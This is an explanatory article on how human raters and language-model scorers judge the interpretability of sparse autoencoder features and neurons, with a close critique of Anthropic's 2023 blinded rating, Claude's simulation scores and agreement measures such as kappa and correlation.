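# Blind human ratings of sparse autoencoder features and neurons, and how well automated scores match them

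## What is rated, how it is scored, and how agreement is measured

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks. In blind rating experiments, a rater looks at small parts of a language model and judges how easy it is to say what each part responds to, without knowing whether it is a neuron or a feature. Neurons come with the network, while researchers extract features from it afterwards using a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. The ratings test whether people find features easier to understand than neurons, as researchers hoped. Human rating is slow and a single autoencoder can have millions of features, so language models now do most of the rating. Further experiments compare their scores with human ones.

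### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It has hidden layers between its input and output, made up of simple units called neurons. At each token, a neuron has one numerical value, called its activation. Researchers can try to find out what a neuron does by collecting the texts on which its activation is high and looking for what they have in common, but often they find no shared pattern. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one recognisable kind of input is called monosemantic.

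One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of text than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few of the properties occur at the same time. Superposition may not be the only cause. Bricken and colleagues also describe a toy case with four equally likely inputs and a single on-off neuron. The prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one input and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training would favour a neuron that responds to two inputs even without superposition.

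A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for the combinations. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, record the activations of one layer as vectors $\mathbf{x}$, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a few active units out of many. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

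Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so that a feature can be completely off. The other half adds up the active features, each multiplied by its own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in activation space:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and obtained between 512 and 131,072 features in different runs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an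 average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Some papers call features "latents".

This training objective doesn't measure whether a person can make sense of a feature. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple metric that would track this but found none satisfactory. They trusted no metric more than human judgement, so they used a human rater.

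### What a rater sees

A neuron and a feature both have one activation per token, so the same display works for either. It shows short excerpts from real text, with stronger colour on tokens where the activation is stronger. For one Claude 3 Sonnet feature, essentially all the strongest activations fall on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The rater forms a hypothesis about the neuron or feature and judges how well the excerpts fit it. Some displays also list the tokens that the neuron or feature makes more likely to come next, so the rater can check the hypothesis without relying on the excerpts. For example, a feature that activates on Arabic script should make Arabic characters more likely.

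The choice of excerpts can change the rating. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in the excerpts with the highest activations, and that their other meanings appear only at lower activations. Even a good feature is less specific at lower activations. When one Arabic-script feature had an activation above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script. When it was barely active, 25% were, which is still far more than chance because Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. A rater who saw only the highest activations would rate this feature as close to perfect and would rate many neurons too highly. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them.

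Weak activations arguably deserve less weight in the score. Templeton and colleagues point out that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and they expect very weak ones to carry little meaning. If so, weighting every interval equally penalises a unit for activity that hardly matters to the model. But when a feature is used as a detector, weak activations on unrelated text are false alarms unless a threshold removes them.

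### What blinding is meant to prevent

In a blinded rating, the rater is not told the unit's type or origin, to keep expectations from biasing the rating. Raters have to judge whether loosely related excerpts share a theme. A rater who knows that the unit is a feature, and hopes that features are interpretable, may search longer for a theme, accept a vaguer one and discount examples that don't fit. The risk of bias is highest when the raters helped write the paper, as they did in Anthropic's 2023 blinded rating of features and neurons.

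Blinding hides only the label, so an experienced rater may sometimes guess from the display whether a unit is a feature or a neuron, because features tend to be active on fewer tokens. Blinding also doesn't remove preferences that apply to both types. If people find it easier to describe a unit that responds to a single word than one that responds to an abstract idea, they will give higher ratings to whichever type has more single-word units.

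### The unit, the explanation and the scorer

A unit's interpretability, the quality of an explanation of it, and the reliability of whoever gives the score are different things, but they are easy to confuse.

A unit is interpretable if a person can recognise what its activating texts have in common. An explanation is a sentence that a person or a model has written about the unit. An interpretable unit can have a poor explanation, and the resulting low score is not evidence against the unit. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it covers all the activating texts (high recall) but also many others (low precision). An explanation that mentions only "don't" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall. Neither fault makes the feature less interpretable.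 A polysemantic neuron, however, may have no short and accurate explanation.

Many human studies rate only explanations. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common method is to show people highly activating inputs and ask whether the explanation describes them. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the authors themselves graded five explanations from 1 to 5 and picked the best, to compare ways of prompting a language model. Such a study can show which prompt works best, but not whether features are clearer than neurons.

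A scorer could apply a clear rule with perfect consistency and still rank units in an order that human raters would reject. To measure how well a scorer agrees with people, researchers need items that both have judged.

### Automated scores

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations and wrote a short explanation. It then received the explanation and five to ten new excerpts, without the true activations, and predicted the activation at each token. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds that the researchers set negative activations to zero and rescaled the rest to whole numbers from 0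 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and around 0 for a useless one. The method is still in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used Gemini Flash, a Google model, as the simulator, with predictions on the same 0-to-10 scale.

OpenAI's summary of the study, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Some of the low scores may be due to GPT-4, which wrote worse explanations than people did. Bills and colleagues then searched for other directions in activation space and adjusted them to raise the score. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that these directions averaged 0.718 in one layer, compared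 with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The gap suggested that neurons were the wrong unit to explain, though Bills and colleagues had optimised the directions for that same score.

Bills and colleagues checked the score in two ways. First, they replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed. This was impractical to do routinely, but the correlation was a reasonable proxy for it. Second, they compared the scores with people's preferences, because GPT-4 both wrote and read the explanations, and a high-scoring explanation might work for GPT-4 in a way that people could not follow. Atkinson and Feucht report that people did prefer the explanations with higher scores. This is evidence that the score can rank explanations roughly as people do, but it does not establish that a neuron at 0.3 is less interpretable to people than a feature at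 0.5. Later researchers have wanted to use such scores for comparisons of this kind.

Other objections concern what the correlation measures. Bills and colleagues often computed it on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts. Bricken and colleagues note that a sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so such a test mainly measures whether the simulator can tell large activations from zero. EleutherAI considers the score biased towards recall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each GPT-4 explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on every mention of a concept and nothing else, and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

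In detection, a simpler task, a language model reads an explanation and a text and decides whether the text activates the unit. The score is usually the share of correct decisions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed it because features are off almost all the time, so the main thing to predict is whether a feature is active at all. In their comparison of design choices, they scored each feature on 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating texts. Detection costs at most a fifth as much as simulation, and explanations score well more easily because the model does not have to find the right token. In a variant called fuzzing, the model sees texts with marked tokens and decides whether the right tokens are marked. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues,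 2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, uses detection with random texts as the non-activating examples. This makes it easier for a broad explanation to score well. Few random texts contain "stop", so "the word stop" would score nearly as well as the correct description of EleutherAI's feature.

A specificity rating is a grade from 0 to 3 for how well a feature's description fits a text that activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues wrote the scale for Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, which graded about 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked features. A 0 means the description is irrelevant to the text. A 1 means it is only vaguely related, or related to a part of the text away from the highlighted tokens. A 2 means it loosely fits the highlighted tokens or fits the text around them, and a 3 means it cleanly identifies them. All the texts come from the feature's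 own activations, so the rating cannot detect when a feature fails to activate on mentions of its concept. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had more difficulty measuring this.

Intruder detection does not use an explanation. The evaluator, a person or a language model, sees a handful of texts, all but one of which activate the unit, and picks the odd one out. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. This task comes closest to measuring the unit itself, because a badly written explanation can't lower the score. People and models can also do exactly the same task, which makes their results easier to compare.

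### Measures of agreement

Suppose that a person and a language model each give eight texts a specificity rating. The ratings here are made up.

| Text | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items with identical ratings. The two match on A, C, E, G and H, which is five of the eight items, or 62.5%.

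Some of those matches would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts them:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. To get $p_e$, multiply the two raters' shares for each grade and add up the results. The person used every grade a quarter of the time and the model used them one, two, two and three times, so $p_e = 0.25 \times (1+2+2+3)/8 = 0.25$. Kappa is then $(0.625-0.25)/(1-0.25) = 0.5$, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

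Pearson correlation measures how closely the ratings follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

For the table, this is $8.5/\sqrt{10 \times 8.875}$, or 0.90. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of ratings, with tied items sharing their average rank. It measures whether the two raters put the texts in the same order, and here it is 0.91.

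So the same ratings give a correlation of 0.9 and a kappa of 0.5. The model's grades are never off by more than one, but the wrong ones are always too high, and correlation ignores a constant offset. If the scale were longer and the model added another point to every rating, both correlations would stay the same while percentage agreement would fall to zero. Plain kappa also counts a miss by one grade as heavily as a miss by three. Often correlation is the only option, because human grades and simulation scores have no common scale.

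Percentage agreement is least informative when nearly all items get the same grade. If two raters each call nine of ten features interpretable but differ on which one is not, they agree on 80% of the features. Chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Correlations can mislead when a sample mixes neurons with features. If a scorer gave every feature one fixed grade and every neuron a lower one, its scores could correlate well with human ratings without distinguishing good features from bad ones.

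All four numbers are calculated as if the person's ratings were exact. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) identifies noise and labelling cost as the two main problems with crowd-sourced ratings of neuron explanations. Noisy ratings create a noise ceiling, a limit on how well even a perfect scorer could appear to agree with people.

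## Anthropic's 2023 blinded rating of features and neurons

Bricken and colleagues examined four features of a small language model in detail. These respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. They picked these four because a short program can recognise such text, which let them check the features on a large scale without relying on human judgement. This would be difficult for most features, since nobody has a simple program for recognising text about fantasy games, for example. To find out how interpretable a typical feature is, and how it compares with a typical neuron, they had a person rate a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which.

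### The model and the sample

The language model has one attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by one layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They chose such a small model partly because it probably has fewer features to find and can be trained for a long time with little compute.

The model's small size also makes it easier to work out which tokens a unit makes more likely, because with only one layer, a unit's effect on the output is close to linear. Each token in the vocabulary has a score as the next token, called a logit. Multiplying the unit's direction by the weights that follow it gives the unit's logit effects, which are the amounts by which it raises or lowers each token's logit. In a deeper model, later layers would process the unit's output further, making this calculation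 less reliable.

The features came from A/1, an autoencoder with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 100 million tokens. Another 292 had ultralow density, activating on fewer than one token in a million, and were unusual in other ways. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups, which left 3,636 features.

Dead features had to be excluded because they give a rater nothing to look at. Excluding the 292 ultralow-density features makes the remaining features look better, because almost none of those excluded seemed interpretable. Bricken and colleagues suspect that they are a by-product of training the autoencoder and do not reflect anything in the language model. Their exclusion makes little difference here, because they are only about 7% of the features that were ever active. Even if all of them had scored 0, the median would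 fall only to the current 46th percentile.

The rating used the 11 equal activation intervals for each remaining unit. The rater formed one hypothesis about the whole unit and then judged each sampled interval separately against it. This took a lot of work, and he scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, an average of about 2.5 of the 11 intervals per unit.

Intervals of equal width can contain very different numbers of activations. The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet also used evenly spaced intervals, and a response to it, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, recommends printing each interval's share of the activations next to its examples. The same information would help readers interpret the 2023 scores. Of the tokens that activated the Arabic-script feature, 81% were in Arabic script. An average over equal intervals would give a different figure, because the strongest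 intervals count as much as the weakest ones, however few activations they contain. The rating therefore describes a unit across its range of activation strengths rather than a randomly chosen activation.

Each excerpt in the paper's displays shows only the selected token and four tokens on each side. If the rater worked from the same excerpts, he could easily have recognised DNA or computer code, but he would have found it harder to spot a topic that becomes clear only over a paragraph. This could have lowered the scores of both features and neurons.

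### The rubric

The rater was Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the paper, who had written the rubric with another co-author, Nicholas Turner. Under the rubric, the rater first forms an interpretation from the unit's activations in all intervals and from its positive logit effects, which are the tokens it makes more likely. The rater then gives points on five items, which are summed to give the rubric score.

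The table lists the rubric's items and applies them to two units from the paper. The scores are invented to show how the rubric works and are not Jermyn's. The first unit is the DNA feature, which activates on long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences, and the tokens it makes most likely are combinations such as AGT and GCC. In another example, it activates on part of the notation "5'-", which comes just before a DNA sequence. The second unit is the polysemantic neuron that responds to academic citations, Korean text and other unrelated input.

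| Item | Points available | DNA feature, strong interval | DNA feature, weak interval | Mixed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Consistency of the highlighted tokens with it | 0–5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Consistency of the positive logit effects with it | 0–3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Separation: if some logit effects do not fit, do they differ clearly in size from those that do? | 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
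| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0–14** | **14** | **12** | **0** |

The weak interval loses two points because some highlighted tokens fit the interpretation less well. The neuron gets 0 on every item because the rater found no interpretation to be confident in or to compare the tokens with.

The points available add up to 15, but a unit can score at most 14. It can get the separation point only if some of its logit effects do not fit the interpretation, which rules out the full 3 points for the consistency of those effects. The two items together are therefore worth at most 3 points. The separation point partly compensates for noise in the logit effects. Bricken and colleagues think that many small logit effects are interference between features that share neurons. A unit that strongly favours a clear group of tokens can still make sense even if it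 has small effects on many unrelated ones.

As the rubric is worded, only the consistency of the highlighted tokens depends on the interval. The other items apply to the whole unit and contribute up to 9 of the 14 points.

### Results

The median neuron scored 0, which Bricken and colleagues take to mean that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, which corresponds to a confident and specific interpretation that fits both the activations and the logit effects. Bricken and colleagues considered features scoring above 8 quite interpretable, though they call this threshold very subjective. Automated scores from Claude were also higher for the features.

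The threshold of 8 is low for a single interval, because a feature with full marks on the other items would score 9 even if none of the interval's highlighted tokens fitted the interpretation. In practice, the poor fit would probably also make the rater less confident in his interpretation. The median of 12 is better evidence, because reaching it requires at least 3 of the 5 points for highlighted tokens. At least half of the feature intervals therefore fitted their interpretation reasonably well.

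Intervals with stronger activations were more consistent with the interpretations than intervals with weaker ones. One possible reason is that the autoencoder found a direction slightly different from the best one. If a feature's direction is at a small angle to the direction the model uses for DNA, the feature will still be strongly active on DNA, but it will also pick up a little of whatever else lies in its direction, which will appear as weak activations on unrelated text. Bricken and colleagues mention this possibility. They do not claim that their features are completely monosemantic, and they say that some polysemanticity may be hidden in the low activations.

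### A single rater

Jermyn had a stake in the result because he was one of the three main drafters of the paper, whose main claim is that features are much more monosemantic than neurons. Blinding made it harder for this stake to affect individual ratings, but could not keep it from influencing the design of the rubric. He and Turner decided that a unit should get points for a specific interpretation and for sensible logit effects. Other researchers might have chosen different items or weights.

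However, different weights would not have removed the gap between the medians. A neuron with a total of 0 has 0 on every item, so it stays at 0 under any weights. A feature interval with a total of 12 is two points short of the maximum, so without the two items on logit effects, for example, it would still have at least 9 of the remaining 11 points.

The result depends much more on Jermyn's decisions about which units had an interpretation at all. One neuron in the model responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and many of the tokens it favours most are Russian or Korean. A lenient rater might accept "text that is not in English" as an interpretation. He could give it 2 points for confidence, 4 for the highlighted tokens, 2 for the logit effects and 1 for specificity, which makes 9. A stricter rater might see several unrelated languages and give it 0. Both would be following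 the rubric, and their scores would be on opposite sides of the threshold. (These scores are also invented.)

A second rater would have shown how often this happens. With only one, nobody can measure inter-rater reliability or estimate the noise ceiling for an automated scorer judged against Jermyn's ratings. Random errors of a few points are unlikely to have produced a 12-point difference between the medians. But if Jermyn was unusually reluctant to accept broad interpretations, other raters would have found a smaller difference. The experiment is good evidence that features were easier to interpret than neurons in this model, but weaker evidence of how much easier.

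Under the rubric, the rater also judges an interpretation on the same examples he used to form it, and it will usually fit those better than new ones. The logit effects could have been an independent check, because the autoencoder isn't trained on them, but the rater looks at them before he settles on an interpretation. The specificity item limits the problem, since a vague interpretation that fits everything loses points there. A stricter procedure would have hidden some intervals and logit effects until the rater had written down his interpretation.

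### How many independent ratings there were

The 412 scores are not 412 independent pieces of evidence. Intervals from the same unit share one interpretation and up to 9 points, so if Jermyn misunderstood a unit, all its intervals would be affected. Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

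Here $n$ is the number of scores (412), $m$ is the average number per unit (about 2.54), and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores from the same unit. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the scores would be equivalent to about 233 independent ones. If it were 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 184, and if every interval of a unit had the same score, the number would fall to 162, the number of units. These values of $\rho$ are only examples, but the number of units is the safer guide to sample size.

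This sample is large enough to detect a difference as large as that between 0 and 12. It is less suitable for finer comparisons, such as interpretability in adjacent intervals, because 412 scores spread over 11 intervals and two types of unit average about 19 per combination.

The medians also differ in what they describe, since Bricken and colleagues report the score of the median neuron but, for features, the score of the median interval. If some features contributed more intervals than others, those features had more influence on the median. Giving each feature and neuron a single score, such as the average over its intervals, would have avoided this.

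### Whether the rater could guess the type

Jermyn did not know which units were features, but he may have been able to guess. Bricken and colleagues found that on random text, an average of 88% of a feature's activations were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's. An excerpt of nine random tokens would therefore have about one active token for a feature and four for a neuron. Jermyn's excerpts were not random, since each came from a chosen activation interval, but the neurons' excerpts probably still had more coloured tokens around the selected one. The difference may be even larger, because Bricken and colleagues also write that a typical feature is active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with features being active on an average of 12% of tokens.

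The content of the excerpts may also have helped Jermyn tell features from neurons. Many features respond to one common word in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical writing. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Jermyn had helped analyse how features divide into narrower ones in larger autoencoders, so he probably knew this pattern well.

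All this is an inference from the numbers and from his other work on the paper, and it does not show that he guessed or that guessing changed his scores. If guessing did change them, the effect would probably have been largest in the weak intervals, where the examples are least clear. There is some evidence against a large effect, because a group of features from a randomised version of the model scored 0 with human raters, so being a sparse autoencoder feature did not guarantee a high score.

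Researchers could test for this problem by asking the rater to guess each unit's type after scoring it, but the guesses would be hard to interpret. A rater who expects features to be clearer will guess "feature" whenever he understands a unit. If features really are clearer, he will often be right, even if nothing else in the display reveals the type. Comparing features and neurons that are active equally often would be more informative, because if the features still scored higher, the number of coloured tokens could not be the reason.

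### What the ratings leave out

The features account for only part of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. The neurons account for all of it because they make up the layer. A high median rating for the features therefore means that people can understand the parts the autoencoder found, but the ratings don't cover the remaining 21%.

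Bricken and colleagues warn against relying too much on the 79%. They calculated it by comparing the reconstruction with a model with the layer removed, which may be too easy a comparison. In informal experiments, a new model with a much smaller layer could reach similarly high percentages. They also expect each further gain in prediction to require more and more features, so the missing part may contain many rare ones.

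The researchers discuss caveats to both the human and the automated experiments, but after inspecting many features themselves, they believe the caveats don't affect the results. They invite readers to check this in the online displays of the features and neurons. Readers can sort the features randomly to get an unbiased sample, or by measures of importance such as maximum activation to examine the last of the caveats. This would bring in more raters, which the original experiment lacked. But the displays show features and neurons separately, so readers know which type they are looking at, and their impressions can't replace a second blinded rating.

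### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, an outside interpretability researcher, repeated part of the work on a different one-layer language model, which was publicly available and used GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU. Bricken and colleagues had discussed their early results with him and published his summary with their paper. He trained an autoencoder on the model's neuron layer and concluded that the core results seemed to replicate and that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. His examples include a feature for words in title case and one for the phrase "and I". He also released two trained autoencoders and a tutorial so that others could try to interpret features themselves.

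Nanda also checked whether the features simply matched individual neurons. About 4% of the features could be explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons. This supports the claim that an autoencoder finds units that researchers would miss by looking at neurons one at a time.

He does not mention a blinded rating, a rubric or a comparison with how interpretable the model's neurons were in his summary. The summary is evidence that someone outside Anthropic could find interpretable features in another small model, but it does not provide a second estimate of the difference between features and neurons or show whether another rater would have agreed with Jermyn.

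Excluding rare features matters more for Nanda's autoencoder than for A/1. He found no dead features, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in ten thousand. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder weights, so they responded to the same direction in activation space, and on one input 95% of them were active together. The same direction appeared when he retrained from different random starting points. He could not work out what it represented, and when he trained an autoencoder that was prevented from using it, another such group formed around a new direction.

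In A/1, the ultralow-density features were too few to change the median much. In Nanda's autoencoder, more than half the features belong to the uninterpretable group, so the median score of a random sample could be close to 0. If the rater excluded that group first, as Bricken and colleagues did with theirs, the median might be high.

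## Claude's scores for the same model, and a case where they reversed the human ranking

Jermyn rated 162 features and neurons by hand. To score many more, Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2 in a version of OpenAI's simulation method. Claude's scores, like Jermyn's ratings, were higher for features than for neurons. Bricken and colleagues also applied both methods to features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The human ratings were higher for the real model's features, but Claude's median score was higher for the shuffled model's features.

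### How Claude scored features and neurons

To write an explanation, Claude received 49 short examples of text with each token's activation rounded to a whole number from 0 to 9. It also received each example's activation interval, the tokens that the unit makes most and least likely to come next, and eight demonstrations that people had written for other features. The prompt asked for a short explanation that did not list specific tokens.

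In a new conversation, Claude received this explanation and 60 new examples of nine tokens each, in random order and without their activations. It predicted the activation of every token, which makes 540 predictions per unit. The examples came from four sources:

| Source | Examples for the explanation | Examples for the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two examples from each | 24 | 24 |
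| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The unit's strongest tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | **49** | **60** |

These figures imply 13 intervals, although Bricken and colleagues describe 11 in the main text. They don't explain the difference.

The examples that show a feature's strongest tokens in other contexts lower the score of an explanation that is too broad. For instance, "the word 'the'" is too broad for a feature that responds to "the" only in text about machine learning.

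The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true activations. If Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually 0, the correlation was undefined and the unit got a score of 0. Pearson correlations gave almost the same results.

This test is stricter than the human rating in one respect, because Claude had to make predictions for new examples. But Claude made all 60 sets of predictions in one response to save computation, so its earlier answers could have influenced later ones. Bricken and colleagues say separate prompts would have been ideal.

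Claude sometimes failed to mark where its explanation began and ended, so all of its reasoning went into the second conversation. This could have revealed specific words that activate the unit. It happened for 19% of neurons and 13% of features, so any advantage would have gone mostly to the neurons. Scores with long and short explanations did not differ significantly.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that Claude predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons. They also cite Cunningham and colleagues, who applied OpenAI's method to a six-layer model and reached the same conclusion. Both results come from language models acting as judges, so the second does not show whether people would agree.

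### The logit test

In a second test, Claude used the same explanations to predict a unit's effects on the next token. It saw 100 tokens and judged whether each would plausibly come next when the unit was active. Half were random and half were among those the unit makes most likely. Bricken and colleagues left out the top ten because Claude had already seen them when it wrote the explanation, so this test provided an independent check that the human rating lacked.

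Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the main text, Bricken and colleagues report an average accuracy of 74% for features and 58% for neurons. The medians, in the appendix, are 74% for features and 53% for neurons. A minority of neurons with high accuracy probably raised the neuron average, while for the typical neuron Claude did little better than guess.

### Importance scoring

The 60 examples are not representative of ordinary text. Half come from selected activation intervals, and another third contain the tokens that activate the unit most strongly. Importance scoring corrects for this by giving each token a weight that reflects how common such examples are. Tokens from random examples have a weight of 1, while tokens from activation interval $k$ have the weight

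$$w_k = d \times p_k$$

where $d$ is the share of all tokens on which the unit is active and $p_k$ is the share of its activations that fall in that interval. Examples with the strongest tokens in other contexts have the same weight as those from the strongest interval.

For most features these weights are tiny. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, the 450 tokens outside the random examples have a total weight of at most about 0.023, even if all the feature's activations are in the strongest interval. The 90 tokens in the ten random examples have a total weight of 90. More than 99.9% of the weight is therefore on random text, where the feature is probably never active.

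A single false alarm can then make the score very low. Suppose Claude wrongly predicts an activation on one random token but correctly predicts whether the feature is active on all the other tokens. If each activation counts as on or off, the weighted correlation is at most about 0.15. Without the weights, one mistake in 540 would barely lower the correlation.

Bricken and colleagues found that many features had importance scores very close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. They suggest this is because neurons are active on more of the random text, which gives Claude some activations to predict. The median neuron was inactive on about 58% of random tokens, compared with about 91% for the median feature. They also note that importance scoring favours explanations that are too narrow, because predicting zero almost everywhere can produce a good score.

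The weights are right in principle for measuring how well an explanation works on ordinary text, which matters if someone wants to use a feature as a detector. But 90 random tokens are far too few. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear in such a sample less than 1% of the time, so its score depends mostly on a few false alarms. The low importance scores are therefore weak evidence that the features' explanations are bad, but they do show that the features' advantage over neurons depends on the mix of text in the test.

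### The reversal

A layer's activations depend on the text as well as on what the model has learned. Even a random network will usually respond differently to different words, and an autoencoder might turn those differences into features that look meaningful. To see how much of their result came from the text alone, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each of the trained model's matrices, which kept the individual values but destroyed the structure learned in training. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model.

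Many of its features respond to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others respond to seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable kind of text, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not make much sense of these features.

People gave higher ratings to the real model's features, but Claude's median score in the activation test was higher for the shuffled model's. To find out why, Bricken and colleagues separated out the single-token features, those for which the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from the strongest interval. Both models had such features, but the shuffled model had more, and they often responded to the same token even in their weakest intervals. These were easy for Claude to explain and predict. Among the remaining features, the real model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about the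 same as polysemantic neurons.

A median can hide this. Suppose that 60% of the shuffled model's features are single-token features with a score of 0.8 and the rest score 0.1. In the real model, 20% are single-token features with a score of 0.7 and the rest score 0.4. The shuffled model's median is 0.8 and the real model's is 0.4, even though the real model has much better scores for features that respond to more than one token. (These numbers are invented.)

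The examples meant to expose overly broad explanations don't help here. If a feature responds to "span" wherever it occurs, "the word 'span'" is a complete explanation and gives correct predictions in any context. Claude's high scores were right in the sense that the features are easy to describe. But the scores only show that the autoencoder can distinguish one word from another, which it could do even if the language model had learned nothing.

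The human ratings differed partly because the rubric included logit effects. These effects are random in the shuffled model, so its features got no points for them. Even a perfect single-token feature could therefore score only 11 points, one less than the median interval of the real model's features scored.

Without the logit items, that perfect single-token feature would get full marks and score at least as high as the median interval. Human raters might then also have preferred the shuffled model's single-token features to typical features of the real model. But the shuffled model's human ratings had a second cluster at 0, which would have stayed there. Whether the overall human ranking would have changed depends on the size of each cluster, which Bricken and colleagues don't give in the text.

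The human total included logit effects, which Claude's activation score left out, so the reversal is not clear evidence that Claude and people judge the same examples differently. In the separate test of logit effects, Claude ranked the models in the same order as the human raters. Its median accuracy was 0.74 for the real model's features and 0.5, no better than guessing, for the shuffled model's. A fairer comparison would have used separate human scores for activations and logit effects.

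The reversal also raises a doubt about the main comparison, because features might beat neurons in the activation test simply by responding to single words. The scores of features that were not single-token are evidence against this. Among these, the shuffled model's features scored about as well as neurons and the real model's features scored higher, so training must have contributed something. But the definition of a single-token feature is narrow. It excludes a feature that responds to both "span" and "spans", which is almost as simple.

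### Whether the scores agree on individual units

Bricken and colleagues say that Jermyn's ratings and Claude's scores agree, but only in that both were higher for features than for neurons. They do not report a correlation between the ratings and scores of the same units.

Calculating such a correlation would have taken little extra work, because Claude's scores appear next to the features in the online displays and Jermyn had already rated a random sample. Correlations within the features and within the neurons would have been the most useful, since the large difference between the two groups could not have inflated them. Comparing the rubric's activation items separately with Claude's activation scores would also have kept the logit effects from distorting the result.

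Without it, there is better evidence for using the automated scores to compare features with neurons than to choose between two features or two autoencoders. The second use is risky because autoencoders can differ in how many single-token features they find. Bricken and colleagues noticed many such features in an autoencoder with few features. Such an autoencoder might have a single feature for the token "P" at the start of a word, where a larger one has many features for "P" in different contexts. The single feature is easier to explain, so the smaller autoencoder could get a higher automated score even though it captures less of what the model has learned.

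### Random models in later research

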